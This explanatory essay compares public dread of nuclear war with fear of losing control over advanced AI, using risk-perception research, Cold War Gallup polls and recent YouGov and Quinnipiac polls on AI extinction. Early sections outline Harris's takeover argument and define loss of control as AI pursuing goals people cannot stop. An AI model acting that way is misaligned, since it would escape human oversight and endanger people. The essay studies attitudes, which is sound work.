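# Why nuclear dread was easier to feel than dread about advanced AI

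## What is dread, and which two dangers are being compared?

Writers on global risk often compare two possible catastrophes, nuclear war and the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Either could kill an unprecedented number of people. After the United States destroyed the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one atomic bomb each in August 1945, anyone who wanted to imagine a nuclear war had photographs, survivors and a death toll to start from. There is no such record for a loss of control over AI. A common explanation of public attitudes is that people dreaded the bomb because they could picture it, and fail to dread advanced AI because they cannot.

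That explanation is plausible, and parts of it are probably right, but it treats several states of mind that psychologists measure separately as if they were one. It also relies on the word "dread", which has two meanings. In ordinary use, dread is felt fear of a large future harm. In research on risk, the "dread factor" is a score that researchers compute from questionnaire ratings, and a hazard can score high on it even when the person filling in the questionnaire feels very little.

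### The claim of a missing fear

The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris made the claim early, in his widely watched TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016). He told the audience that his scenario was both terrifying and likely, but that most of them would still find it "kind of cool". He said nobody would have enjoyed the talk if he had convinced them that their grandchildren faced a global famine. In his view, people, himself included, don't have "an appropriate emotional response" to the dangers of AI.

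Harris's case for the danger has three premises: intelligence is information processing in physical systems, people will keep improving their machines, and humans are nowhere near the top of the scale of possible intelligence. If all three hold, people will eventually build machines far more competent than themselves, and even a slight difference between the machines' goals and human goals could then be fatal. He compared this to how people treat ants. People don't hate ants, and sometimes step around them, but they wipe them out without a qualm when they want to put up a building.

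He had much less evidence that the emotion was missing, only his own feelings and the mood of a conference hall six years before ChatGPT reached the public. His comparison was also slightly uneven, because he illustrated the famine with a photograph and AI with a caricature of a robot army, a scenario he then dismissed as unlikely.

PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its article *The difficult psychology of existential risk* says that fear of human extinction by AI often sets in only after people have thought about it for a long time. People may "rationally consider" the idea that humanity might one day cease to exist, PauseAI writes, "but they will not feel it." It gives several reasons. Evolution equipped people to fear heights, big animals with sharp teeth, sudden loud noises and things that move in an S-shape, and a superintelligent AI is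 none of these. People believe what they have seen, and nobody can see an extinction before it is too late. Every earlier prophet of the end of the world turned out to be wrong. People also avoid thinking about their own deaths, and they do not care ten times as much about a thousand deaths as about a hundred.

Neither Harris nor PauseAI compares AI with nuclear war. Harris's talk mentions nuclear war only as something terrible enough to stop progress in computing. Most of PauseAI's reasons why people fail to dread AI apply just as well to nuclear war. A missile in a silo has no teeth either, nobody has seen a nuclear extinction, and a hundred million deaths in a nuclear exchange are as hard to feel as a hundred million deaths from any other cause. If these reasons were a full explanation, people would have failed to dread the bomb too. Explaining the difference requires causes that apply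 to only one of the dangers, such as a remembered event, actual victims, a hostile state, or a technology that people enjoy using.

Whether an emotional response is "appropriate" also depends on what the person believes. If someone rejects one of Harris's three premises, and so thinks loss of control very unlikely, their calm fits their beliefs. The interesting case is someone who accepts the argument and stays calm anyway. Readers can't distinguish these two cases using a survey that reports only how many people are calm.

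### What would have to happen

Nuclear war means the use of nuclear weapons by states at war. These weapons exist, and people have counted them. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 12,300 as of 2025. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China hold more than 11,800 of them, and Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea hold the rest.

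Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work and can act on their own. Loss of control is the outcome in which such systems pursue goals that people did not choose, and people can no longer stop them. This definition excludes much of what worries people about AI. Harris also kept the dangers apart. He asked his audience to imagine a perfectly safe superintelligence that behaves exactly as its makers intend. Even with people in control of the machine, he foresaw mass unemployment, a few trillionaires, and rival powers going "berserk" at a rumour that a company was about to switch it on.

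Fraud and other misuse also fall outside the definition, because a human chooses the goal. European regulators make a similar distinction. The 2025 paper *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* reports that the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control separately from cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. An AI system that helped somebody build an atomic bomb would come under the last of these categories.

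People who answer questions about AI make this distinction too. Respondents in a University of Zurich study clearly distinguished abstract scenarios from tangible present problems, and worried more about the present problems. People who say they are worried about "AI" may therefore be thinking of a present problem, such as their job.

The two dangers also differ in that nuclear war is an act, while loss of control is a condition. Governments would start a nuclear war on a date that survivors could name, but people might lose control of AI without noticing when it happened.

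### Belief, stated concern, salience and fear

Susan Fiske (1986) began *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* by describing a friend who had cancer and a one-in-three chance of dying of it. The friend understood and fully believed the diagnosis but felt little fear. She pictured her death mostly in the abstract, talked more about missing the city and her trips to the country than about missing people, believed that she could do nothing to change the odds, and did not worry very often.

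Belief here means taking a danger to be real and giving it some likelihood. Felt fear is the emotion itself, with its tight stomach and lost sleep. Stated concern and salience are easy to mistake for either one. Stated concern is what people answer when an interviewer asks whether a danger worries them, and someone can truthfully say "very worried" about a danger they last thought of a year ago. Salience is how readily the danger comes to mind when nobody has mentioned it. Researchers gauge it with open questions ("What worries you these days?") or with traces such as internet searches.

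Attention to a danger can collapse while the danger remains. *Apocalypse now or later?* (Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori, 2024) reports that Italian searches for "nuclear war" peaked on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. They had fallen by half by mid-March and to a fifth of the peak by mid-April. By July they were back to about their pre-crisis level, although the warheads still existed.

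The same researchers questioned 397 Italians three times during those months, asking separately about how likely a nuclear war was and about their worry and fear. Judgements of likelihood fell steadily as the volume of war news shrank, while worry and fear changed in a pattern similar to the emotional tone of the headlines. Three rounds of interviews cannot establish that headlines caused either change, but they do show that belief and feeling about one danger can change differently within half a year.

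This report focuses on the feeling of dread largely because feelings predict behaviour better than perceived risk does. In work by Zhang and colleagues on travel during the COVID-19 pandemic, cited by Lauriola and colleagues, heavier news coverage was associated with both more worry and a higher perceived chance of infection, but only worry was associated with people's intentions about travelling abroad. Kause and colleagues add two kinds of response to nuclear weapons, actions (writing to a representative, giving money) and knowledge, and neither follows automatically from fear.

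The claim that people consider the danger of AI without feeling it is about a gap between belief and felt fear. Psychologists described the same gap for nuclear war decades earlier. *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, Fiske's Cold War review of the evidence, examined the discrepancy between what people believed about the horrors of nuclear war and their relative lack of feeling and action.

### How researchers put dread on a map

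The standard way to measure reactions to hazards is the psychometric paradigm, which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues introduced in 1978 and Slovic summarised in *Science* in 1987. *Rating the Risks*, an early report from this research, describes the procedure in detail.

The researchers asked three groups of lay people and one group of experts to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk, including handguns, swimming, X-rays and nuclear power. Participants gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky as the least risky item. Members of the League of Women Voters and students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts judged it much less risky.

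Lay people's mistakes about death rates explained only part of the difference between their scores and the experts'. The experts' scores followed estimates of annual deaths closely, while the lay scores followed them only moderately. Disaster potential explained some of the rest. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, although an official safety study had estimated 3,300 prompt deaths in the worst credible accident.

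The participants then rated every hazard on nine further scales, such as whether people run the risk voluntarily and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. Ratings on many of the scales were correlated. For instance, when participants rated a risk as voluntary, they usually also rated it as well known and controllable. Correlated ratings like these are suited to factor analysis, a technique for replacing many correlated measurements with a few underlying ones.

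Suppose each hazard has nine average ratings, z₁ to z₉, rescaled to a common spread. The analyst looks for weights w₁ to w₉, whose squares sum to 1, that make the total w₁z₁ + … + w₉z₉ vary as much as possible from hazard to hazard. This total is the first component. The next component is another weighted total, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Finally, the analyst rotates the axes so that each scale counts heavily towards one factor and lightly towards the other, which makes the factors easier to name. *Rating the Risks* needed only two factors. Researchers came to call them dread and unknown, and a hazard's scores on the two give it a place on a map.

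Nuclear war sits at the far end of the dread axis. According to Lauriola and colleagues, it ranked as the most dreadful danger of all in the research that produced the model. Nuclear *power* is the hazard that belongs at the extreme of both the dread and unknown axes, although some retellings put nuclear war there. Respondents in *Rating the Risks* scored nuclear power at or near the worst end of every scale, judging it involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. A hydrogen bomb would probably score much lower on the unknown factor than a leaking reactor, because it kills at once, the people under it know what it is, and physicists understand it well.

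*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) presents the Basel Risk Norms, the largest data set of this kind, which covers 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. One sample of 1,506 people rated overall riskiness, and another of 2,360 rated the hazards on nine scales. These ratings cannot settle how AI compares with nuclear danger. The team finished collecting them in October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and participants were reacting to the term "artificial intelligence", which covers chess programs and job losses as well as loss of control.

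We can compare the two dangers on each of the nine scales by assuming that a respondent accepts each scenario as its proponents describe it. The right-hand columns below are based on our reading of the scales' definitions, not on survey data.

| Scale in the Basel Risk Norms | Nuclear war | Loss of control of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary or involuntary | Involuntary | Involuntary, though people choose to use AI |
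| Death immediate or delayed | Immediate from blast, delayed from fallout and famine | Unclear |
| Known to the people exposed | Yes | Mostly not |
| Known to science | Largely | Poorly |
| Controllable by the individual | No | No |
| New or old | New in 1945, old now | New |
| Kills one at a time or many at once | Many at once | Many at once, in the fatal versions |
| Fatal | Yes | In some versions |
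| Calm or dread | Dread | The point in dispute |

On paper, the two dangers look alike on most of the scales that make up the dread factor and differ mainly on the scales for the unknown. A respondent who took the AI scenario seriously would have to give it a high dread score just to describe it accurately. Only one of the nine scales concerns emotion. For that scale, Hussain and colleagues asked whether "individuals" can reason calmly about the risk or have great dread of it, so a respondent could answer "great dread" about people in general while feeling calm.

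Melvyn Griffiths (2015), in *Judging dread*, tested this weakness by giving 1,838 respondents from 28 countries questionnaires on the dread scales, some worded neutrally and some emotionally. If the scales measured feeling, the emotional wording should have changed the answers. It did so mainly for personal control and voluntary choice. It barely changed judgements of how severe the consequences would be, and those judgements contributed most to the dread factor. Griffiths concluded that the factor is primarily an unemotional measure of severity. Emotional wording is a weak way to induce fear, so the result doesn't show that real fear would leave such judgements unchanged. But it is a good reason not to treat a high dread score as evidence of fear.

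Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist and persistent critic of the paradigm, held that it measures dread badly and that dread explains little of perceived risk. This seems to conflict with the Basel data, where the main component correlates with riskiness at 0.82. The conflict arises partly because that correlation uses mean ratings across 1,004 hazards, and averaging removes the disagreements between people. A score can therefore predict very well which hazards a population calls risky but reveal little about which people are afraid.

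The map is also less well supported than its fame suggests. In the Basel data, two components account for almost 80 percent of the variation in the nine scales, but most of that comes from the first, and the second explains barely more than the third, fourth or fifth. The scales also don't group as the classic model predicts, because newness and being unknown correlate with the first component at least as strongly as with the second. Dread and the unknown are therefore less clearly separate with a thousand hazards than with thirty.

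### Vivid outcomes and neglected odds

The psychometric map describes hazards. It doesn't explain why a picture should make any difference to how people judge them, and for that psychologists turn to other ideas. (One of these, the affect heuristic, is the habit of judging risk and benefit together from a single good or bad feeling.)

Availability, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973, is the habit of judging an event more likely when examples of it are easy to recall or imagine. After the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, people rated another nuclear disaster as more probable. Nuclear war is a less obvious case, because hardly anyone alive remembers the use of nuclear weapons. Lauriola and colleagues argue that films, documentaries and news can substitute for memory, since vivid imagery closely resembles personal experience. If that is right, the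 contrast with AI cannot be fully explained by the fact that nuclear weapons have been used and an AI catastrophe hasn't happened, because most people know Hiroshima only through images, and film-makers can also produce images of things that never happened.

Availability is strictly a claim about belief, that an easily pictured event will seem more *probable*. The "risk as feelings" hypothesis, which George Loewenstein and colleagues put forward in 2001, applies more directly to fear. They argued that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered judgement of it, and that the emotion frequently guides their behaviour when the two conflict. Feelings depend much more on how vividly a person can imagine the outcome than on its probability.

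Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published a related experiment in the same year. They asked people to imagine facing a 1 percent or 99 percent chance of a bad outcome and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. For some the outcome was losing money, and for others it was a painful electric shock. Someone who weighed outcomes strictly by their odds would pay 99 times as much to avoid the higher chance as the lower one. People offered much more to avoid losing money when the loss was nearly certain, but only a little more to avoid the shock when it was. Those who pictured the shock wanted to avoid it, and knowing it was very unlikely did little to reassure them.

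The Basel data offer some support for this. Hussain and colleagues could predict about 82 percent of the variation in riskiness from the nine psychometric scales, and about 91 percent when they added a model of free associations, the words that come to people's minds when they hear a cue word. The associations evidently contain information about riskiness that the scales leave out.

An imaginary shock is far less serious than the end of civilisation. The experiment also measured prices rather than fear, and its participants knew the exact odds, which nobody knows for nuclear war or AI. Still, the finding leads to a more specific prediction than "people fear what they can picture". If people respond to nuclear war as they did to the shock, and to loss of control as they did to the money, the gap in feeling should be widest among people who think both events improbable. It should shrink among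 people who have come to think loss of control likely, because feelings about an outcome people can't picture depend mostly on the odds. That would fit PauseAI's observation that the fear tends to arrive late, after a good deal of thinking.

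## Was nuclear dread as easy to feel as it looks now?

People who contrast today's calm about AI with the old fear of the bomb are probably thinking of a few scenes, such as children crouching under school desks, or the parents in October 1962 who moved a child's bed into their own room because it might be the family's last night. These things happened in a few short stretches of a Cold War that lasted more than forty years, and the people involved were unusually frightened. These scenes don't show how everyone else felt, or how people felt in the dull years between crises. Pollsters began asking about this in 1945.

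### Scientists who wanted people to be afraid

In August 1945, the week the war was ending, Gallup found that 85 percent of Americans approved of using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities. In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), the historian Paul Boyer described relief and pride mixed with fear that another country might one day do the same to an American city. Forty years after the bombing, Fiske found that the typical American still thought it necessary and proper but rejected any further use of the weapon.

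Some of the scientists who had worked on the bomb thought the public was not frightened enough. They founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945, and its editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, later described its purpose as preserving civilisation "by scaring men into rationality". The chemist Harold Urey published an article called "I'm a Frightened Man" in *Collier's* in January 1946, and told readers that he was writing to frighten them too. The scientists wanted an international authority to control atomic energy and hoped frightened citizens would demand one.

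The scientists got plenty of attention but no international authority. Two months after the war, 53 percent of Americans told Gallup that protection against atomic bombs was possible, which the scientists were denying. According to Fiske, psychologists first set out to calm the public, but these efforts tapered off when ordinary people turned out to be less concerned than the psychologists had assumed. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) quotes a December 1946 speech by Bernard Baruch, who had presented the American plan for international control to the United Nations. He was already complaining that familiarity made the danger seem "less and less threatening".

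If the pictures from Hiroshima had been enough to create dread, physicists and chemists would hardly have needed a campaign. But Americans may have been calm because only the United States had the bomb until 1949, which gave them good reason not to fear an atomic attack before then.

### War scares and fallout

For the years after that, *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) reprints a long series of Gallup poll results that Smith had collected for a 1988 study of nuclear anxiety. The polls asked Americans whether they expected another world war within five years. The question did not mention nuclear weapons, but Fiske reports that between 63 and 79 percent of Americans since 1946 had believed that any major war would be nuclear.

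| Date of poll | Expected a world war within five years | Events at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 1951 | 76% | Korean War |
| October 1953 | 56% | Months after the Korean armistice |
| August 1959 | 19% | Alarm about fallout from tests |
| September 1961 | 53% | Berlin crisis |
| April 1963 | 24% | Six months after the Cuban missile crisis |
| June 1965 | 34% | American escalation in Vietnam |

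Gallup changed the wording several times, so differences of a few points mean little, but wording can't explain a fall from 76 to 19 percent. The peak came in 1951, before the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb. Conventional fighting in Korea apparently did more to make people expect a world war than more powerful nuclear weapons did later.

At the low point in August 1959, hardly anyone expected a world war soon. Yet the *Saturday Evening Post* ran a feature that month called "Fallout: The Silent Killer", and Boyer cites a survey from that year in which 64 percent of Americans listed war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem. The low estimate of the odds may have done little to make nuclear war seem less urgent, just as people who imagined an electric shock would pay nearly as much to avoid a small chance of it as a large one.

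Much of the fear in those years was also about fallout from weapons tests rather than a future war. The hydrogen bomb tests of 1954 spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, had begun to show up in wheat and milk, and scientists were warning of leukaemia, bone cancer and genetic damage. The best-known campaign group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), ran an advertisement in which the paediatrician Benjamin Spock, his brow furrowed, looked at a young girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." Parents who shared his worry were worrying about their family's everyday food. By late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted to keep the temporary halt to testing.

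Survey respondents worry more about AI's present problems than about abstract scenarios, and critics sometimes take this as a sign that those scenarios have failed to move people. But part of what people now remember as dread of nuclear war was also fear of a present problem, which a treaty could fix without removing a single warhead.

Attitudes to civil defence are another reason to be cautious about how much dread Americans felt in the 1950s and early 1960s. In 1960, 72 percent of Americans told Gallup they would favour a law requiring every community to build public bomb shelters. The following year President Kennedy went on television to urge a shelter programme and received a flood of panicky requests for advice, and the government distributed 35 million copies of a booklet. Yet in January 1963, when interviewers showed Americans a list of eight national issues, 41 percent picked fallout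 shelters as the *least* important, far more than picked any other issue. Supporting a shelter law in an interview takes little effort, so it is poor evidence of dread.

### The week of the missiles

The Cuban missile crisis should be the strongest example of nuclear dread. On 22 October 1962, Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he spoke of a war in which even the fruits of victory would be ashes. A student at the University of Michigan reported feeling "numb, afraid, and helpless". The presidential scholar Richard Neustadt recalled that Harvard students were scared for their lives.

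Smith found much less panic outside the universities. The National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago happened to have interviewed people in four small Illinois towns that March. When the crisis came, it sent interviewers back to the best-off and the worst-off of the four, where they spoke to 547 of the same people between 27 October and 4 November. Caplovitz (1963) first described the study in *In the Shadows of the Bomb*, and Smith returned to its figures forty years later.

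How frightened these people look depends heavily on the question. The share who had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the previous week had risen from 27 percent in March to 65 percent. About 35 percent said they were very worried about Cuba and believed most people were too. When interviewers asked an open question about what had been on their minds most that week, 41 percent mentioned Cuba, but only 2 percent of all the worries they named were about surviving a war. 11.5 percent said they had done something differently because of Cuba, and about 4 percent had done something for their safety.

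The physical signs were just as unremarkable. Of eight symptoms of stress, four became more common and four less common. Fewer people thought about death than in the spring, and the share who called themselves very happy rose from 23 to 28 percent. But good moods became rarer, and Smith reports a noticeable increase in drinking.

The timing of the interviews weakens this evidence. Washington and Moscow reached a settlement on 28 October, the second day of interviewing, so many of these people were probably speaking after the danger had passed. 45 percent said that the Cuban situation had made war *less* likely. Relief could easily have affected what they said about their happiness, but it is harder to see how it could have made them forget stocking the cellar or driving the children out to a relative's farm. The rarity of such preparations is the study's most convincing finding, although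 the study covered only two small towns in Illinois.

### The quiet after 1963

By April 1963 only 5 percent of Americans expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure of the 1950s and 1960s. In September the Senate ratified the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended American, Soviet and British tests above ground, and the movement against the bomb more or less collapsed. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, drew twenty-five in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. In January 1964 Rabinowitch, who had spent eighteen years trying to keep people frightened, lamented that the "acute concern and frantic search for solutions did not last long".

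Boyer reports that the share of Americans who listed war as the nation's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent in 1965. He takes the two figures from different survey sources, which may not have asked the same question, so the true fall could have been smaller. By 1969, attention had clearly shifted to Vietnam. When Gallup asked people that year for the two or three most important problems facing the country, 63 percent mentioned Vietnam and only 2 percent mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

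The weapons were still there. The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it. The later tests were all underground, and some of the bombs were fifty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. American engineers also worked out how to put up to sixteen separately aimed warheads on one missile.

Boyer gives several reasons why people stopped worrying anyway. Treaties and summits looked like progress. He grants that this impression was partly correct, since the fear of nuclear war depends on how likely leaders seem to use the weapons as well as on how many they have. Deterrence theory reassured people that both sides would keep their missiles for ever and never fire them. A small circle of experts discussed the details in acronyms that outsiders could not follow. Nuclear power stations gave the atom a friendlier image.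 The main reason was the Vietnam War, because television showed people dying in it every day. At a meeting of SANE's board in July 1966, nuclear disarmament was item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted mostly to the war, and three years later the organisation dropped "Nuclear" from its name.

He also describes a loss of immediacy in the late 1960s. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank wrote in 1967 that missiles "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled", and that people therefore scarcely thought about them. Others called the danger theoretical, remote and inconceivable to most people. PauseAI makes nearly the same complaint about AI today. Yet Americans had the same photographs of Hiroshima in 1969 as in 1959, so something other than the photographs must explain why the fear came and went.

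The fear returned at the end of the 1970s, and Ronald Reagan's revival of the Cold War brought a new wave of protest. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* cites Gallup polls from the end of 1983 in which 52 percent of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or more. By 1989 that share had fallen to 29 percent.

### What people pictured, and how often

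Even in the early 1980s, Americans were calmer about nuclear war than the protests suggest. Fiske reviewed more than fifty studies of how American adults saw it and concluded that most people seldom thought or worried about it. When an interviewer asked what emotions it brought to mind, the typical person did name fear, terror and worry. Antinuclear activists thought about it unusually often, but still only for several minutes a day.

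Poll results on nuclear fear depend heavily on the form of the question. An open question, such as "What is the most important problem facing the country?", mostly measures salience. A closed question offers a list, and people choose dangers from it that they would never have brought up themselves. In January 1963, 24 percent of Americans picked "danger of a world war" from a list of eight issues. In a 1986 article, Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick showed that few people named nuclear war in answer to an open question, but many chose it from a list. Neither format measures the true level of fear. The word "problem" may also lead people to name things that are already happening, like inflation, rather than things that might happen one day.

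What people pictured matters just as much for the comparison with AI, because nuclear dread is usually explained by how easy the bomb was to picture. In 1983 Fiske, Felicia Pratto and Mark Pavelchak published a telephone survey of people in Pittsburgh, who on average put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three. Asked to describe such a war, they gave about twice as much abstract content as concrete content. A typical answer was "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up." Some mentioned burning buildings, screaming or charred bodies. But overall they described damage to things more than harm to people, whereas survivors of Hiroshima talk almost entirely about human misery.

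After nearly four decades of mushroom clouds in magazines and films, most Americans had a bleak and rather vague idea of nuclear war. Fiske acknowledges that people may keep their answers short and general when talking to a stranger on the telephone. Therapists did meet patients with vivid visions of the end, but those patients were not typical of the public. "Everybody dies" is also roughly what people can say about an AI catastrophe.

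The vividness may still have mattered for a minority. Activists pictured nuclear war more concretely and in more detail than other people did. It is unclear whether the detailed images or the activism came first, because someone who thinks about nuclear war every day will fill in the details.

### Numbness or realism

Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist at Yale, gave the most famous explanation of why people who expected to die in a nuclear war thought about it so little. He interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and wanted to know how they had carried on after what they had seen. In a 1964 article and then in his book *Death in Life* (1968), he argued that they had shut down their feelings, which he called psychic numbing.

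He then applied the idea to people who had only heard of the bomb. He argued that people normally cope with their own deaths by expecting something of themselves to live on, in their children, their work or nature. A nuclear war threatens all of these at once. Since nobody can face that and still carry on with daily life, people deaden their feelings about what they know, and the fear continues underneath. Lifton thought it showed in unexpected ways, including fleeting relationships and the revival of the occult.

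The second step is much weaker than the first. The survivors had walked through a burned city full of corpses, and an interviewer could ask them whether their feelings shut down afterwards. Numbness might explain why an office worker in Ohio never thinks about missiles, but so might ordinary inattention. One hint of buried fear comes from an evening in November 1965, when the power failed across the north-eastern United States and many people jumped to the conclusion that a nuclear war had begun. But that shows only that the idea came readily to mind, as it would for anyone who had lived through the Cuban missile crisis three years earlier.

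Boyer objects that if the thought of nuclear war numbs people, it should have numbed them in 1960 as well as in 1970, yet in 1960 thousands of them filled Madison Square Garden to call for an end to the arms race. He still thinks that people are inclined towards numbness, and that politics and culture sometimes encourage this and sometimes work against it. That is sensible, but it leaves most of the explaining to politics and culture. Numbing is also hard to test, because its defenders can count terror as evidence of the fear and calm as evidence of the numbing.

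Fiske offered another explanation, which does not assume that people were suppressing their fear. Most people believed they could do nothing to prevent a nuclear war, and they may well have been right. If so, it was not irrational to attend to other things. She also warned researchers that they were likely to project their own alarm onto the public. Someone who studies nuclear war for a living can easily assume that everyone else is suppressing the same dread.

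Some evidence fits this reading well. Activists differed from other people above all in how often they thought about nuclear war and in how strongly they believed that citizens could help prevent it. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* summarises a study that separated two attitudes in a large annual survey of students, and found that they barely correlated. Concern about nuclear war went with an interest in government and a belief in one's own political influence, but someone could be very concerned without despairing, or the reverse. There is also the matter of savings. In telephone surveys in 1990, Americans who were more afraid that nuclear war was likely were less likely to be saving money. They could not change foreign policy, but they could decide whether to put something aside for a future that might not come. (People who save little may of course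 be gloomier for other reasons.)

Still, powerlessness explains a lack of action better than a lack of fear. Many airline passengers are terrified of turbulence although they can't fly the plane. People who were calm in the 1980s also had very different reasons. In one preliminary study that Fiske describes, "romanticists" trusted human goodness to prevent a war, while "altruistic fatalists" thought a war quite possible and impossible to prevent, yet both groups felt little anxiety. Survivalists thought a war likely but expected to live through it, and did not report being worried. A single mechanism, whether numbing or realism, is unlikely to explain all three groups.

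Fiske thought that answering the question would require in-depth interviews with a representative sample of people, and as far as she knew, nobody had done them. There has not been much research since. Kause and colleagues found 256 suitable studies of how people have responded to nuclear weapons since the Cold War, but the researchers do not yet form a coherent community.

### Easier to arouse

In *The psychological power of nuclear weapons*, the historian Wellerstein (2016) thinks Americans worried too little about nuclear weapons in the late 1940s and too much in the following decade. He says this in passing, and also asks who should decide how much fear is right.

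The first half of his judgement seems fair, though no other country had a bomb until 1949. The second half depends on which belief one looks at. In 1951 three quarters of Americans expected a world war within five years. That none came does not by itself prove the expectation unreasonable, and Wellerstein himself suggests that fear of war helped Kennedy and Khrushchev avoid one in 1962. But people in the early 1950s were remarkably hopeful about what a war would do. In a survey from that time, 68 percent thought the military would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage. Only about 40 percent of Americans in the 1950s rated their own chances of surviving as poor, compared with about 70 percent in the early 1980s. So Americans in the decade that Wellerstein considers too fearful were too relaxed about the consequences of war, even allowing for the smaller arsenals of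 the time.

"Easier to feel" can therefore fairly mean that nuclear dread was easier to arouse, but not that most people felt it most of the time. People readily expressed fear when an interviewer asked about the bomb. A presidential speech or a report about milk could remind people of it when they had not thought about it for months, and they could forget it again just as fast. For a decade and a half after 1963, most people hardly seem to have felt the dread at all.

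People remember moments of nuclear dread better than the periods when it faded. When the pollster Harris asked Americans in 1983 what they remembered most about Kennedy, more of them mentioned the missile crisis than anything else, but nobody remembers a week in 1969 when they didn't think about the bomb. A fair comparison with AI has to include such weeks. It also has to match the questions, comparing the share of people who bring up AI unprompted with the 2 percent who brought up nuclear war unprompted in 1969, not with the 65 percent who had thought about the bomb in the worst week of the Cold War.

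## How much do people fear advanced AI, and what do they fear about it?

A few months after ChatGPT's public release, an unusually large YouGov poll asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on ..." (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 3 April 2023). Nineteen percent said they were very concerned and another 27 percent somewhat concerned.

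Some people objected to the order of the questions because, before the extinction questions, respondents had read one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore polled another 1,000 citizens a few days later. It dropped the first of those questions, moved the second after the extinction questions, let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI among nine possible causes. Ten percent chose "impossible", but 46 percent were again concerned.

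Stated concern then fell. YouGov found 43 percent in November 2023, and MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reports 36 percent for a YouGov poll a year later. By June 2025, YouGov was reporting that concern had risen since March. The highest figure comes from a different pollster's report, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Date | Pollster and sample | What AI might do | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
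|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 adults | Cause the end of the human race | 19% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov, 1,000 citizens | The same, among nine causes | 18% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | YouGov, 1,989 adults | Cause the end of the human race | 18% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | YouGov, 1,110 adults, via MarketingProfs | Cause the end of the human race | Not given | 36% |
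| Released 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll, national sample of adults | Potentially threaten human survival | 38% | 73% |

Part of the jump to 73 percent is probably real, but part must come from the wording. Something can threaten human survival without ending it, and "could potentially" makes the statement easy to agree with. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, also from September 2026, compares answers about AI ending humanity with those from 2023 and finds a smaller change. Concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. The national figure on YouGov's question was therefore below 61 percent, unless moderates are more worried than liberals, which would be odd.

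Oddly, the whole rise also came from one side of politics. If events had simply frightened people, they should have frightened some conservatives too. President Trump had dismissed the warnings about extinction, and some people's answers may reflect whom they trust more than how they feel. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar split for 18–21 September, when 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The website Clearer Thinking, however, compared sixteen concerns about AI and found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern, so the split may depend on the question or the date. The parties did not differ this way on nuclear war, which 56 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans chose when YouGov (2025) asked Americans about likely causes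 of extinction.

### How far behind nuclear war?

Nuclear war ranks above AI in every poll here that covers both as causes of extinction. The size of the gap depends mostly on the form of the question.

| Form of question | Poll | Nuclear | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you? (very or somewhat) | YouGov, US, April 2023 | 66% | 46% | 1.4 |
| How likely is it to end humanity? (at least somewhat) | YouGov, US, April 2023 | 70% | 44% | 1.6 |
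| Choose up to three causes from a list | YouGov, US, August 2025 | 55% | 16% | 3.4 |
| Write down three causes, with no list | Rethink Priorities, Britain, summer 2024 | 42% | 9% | 4.7 |

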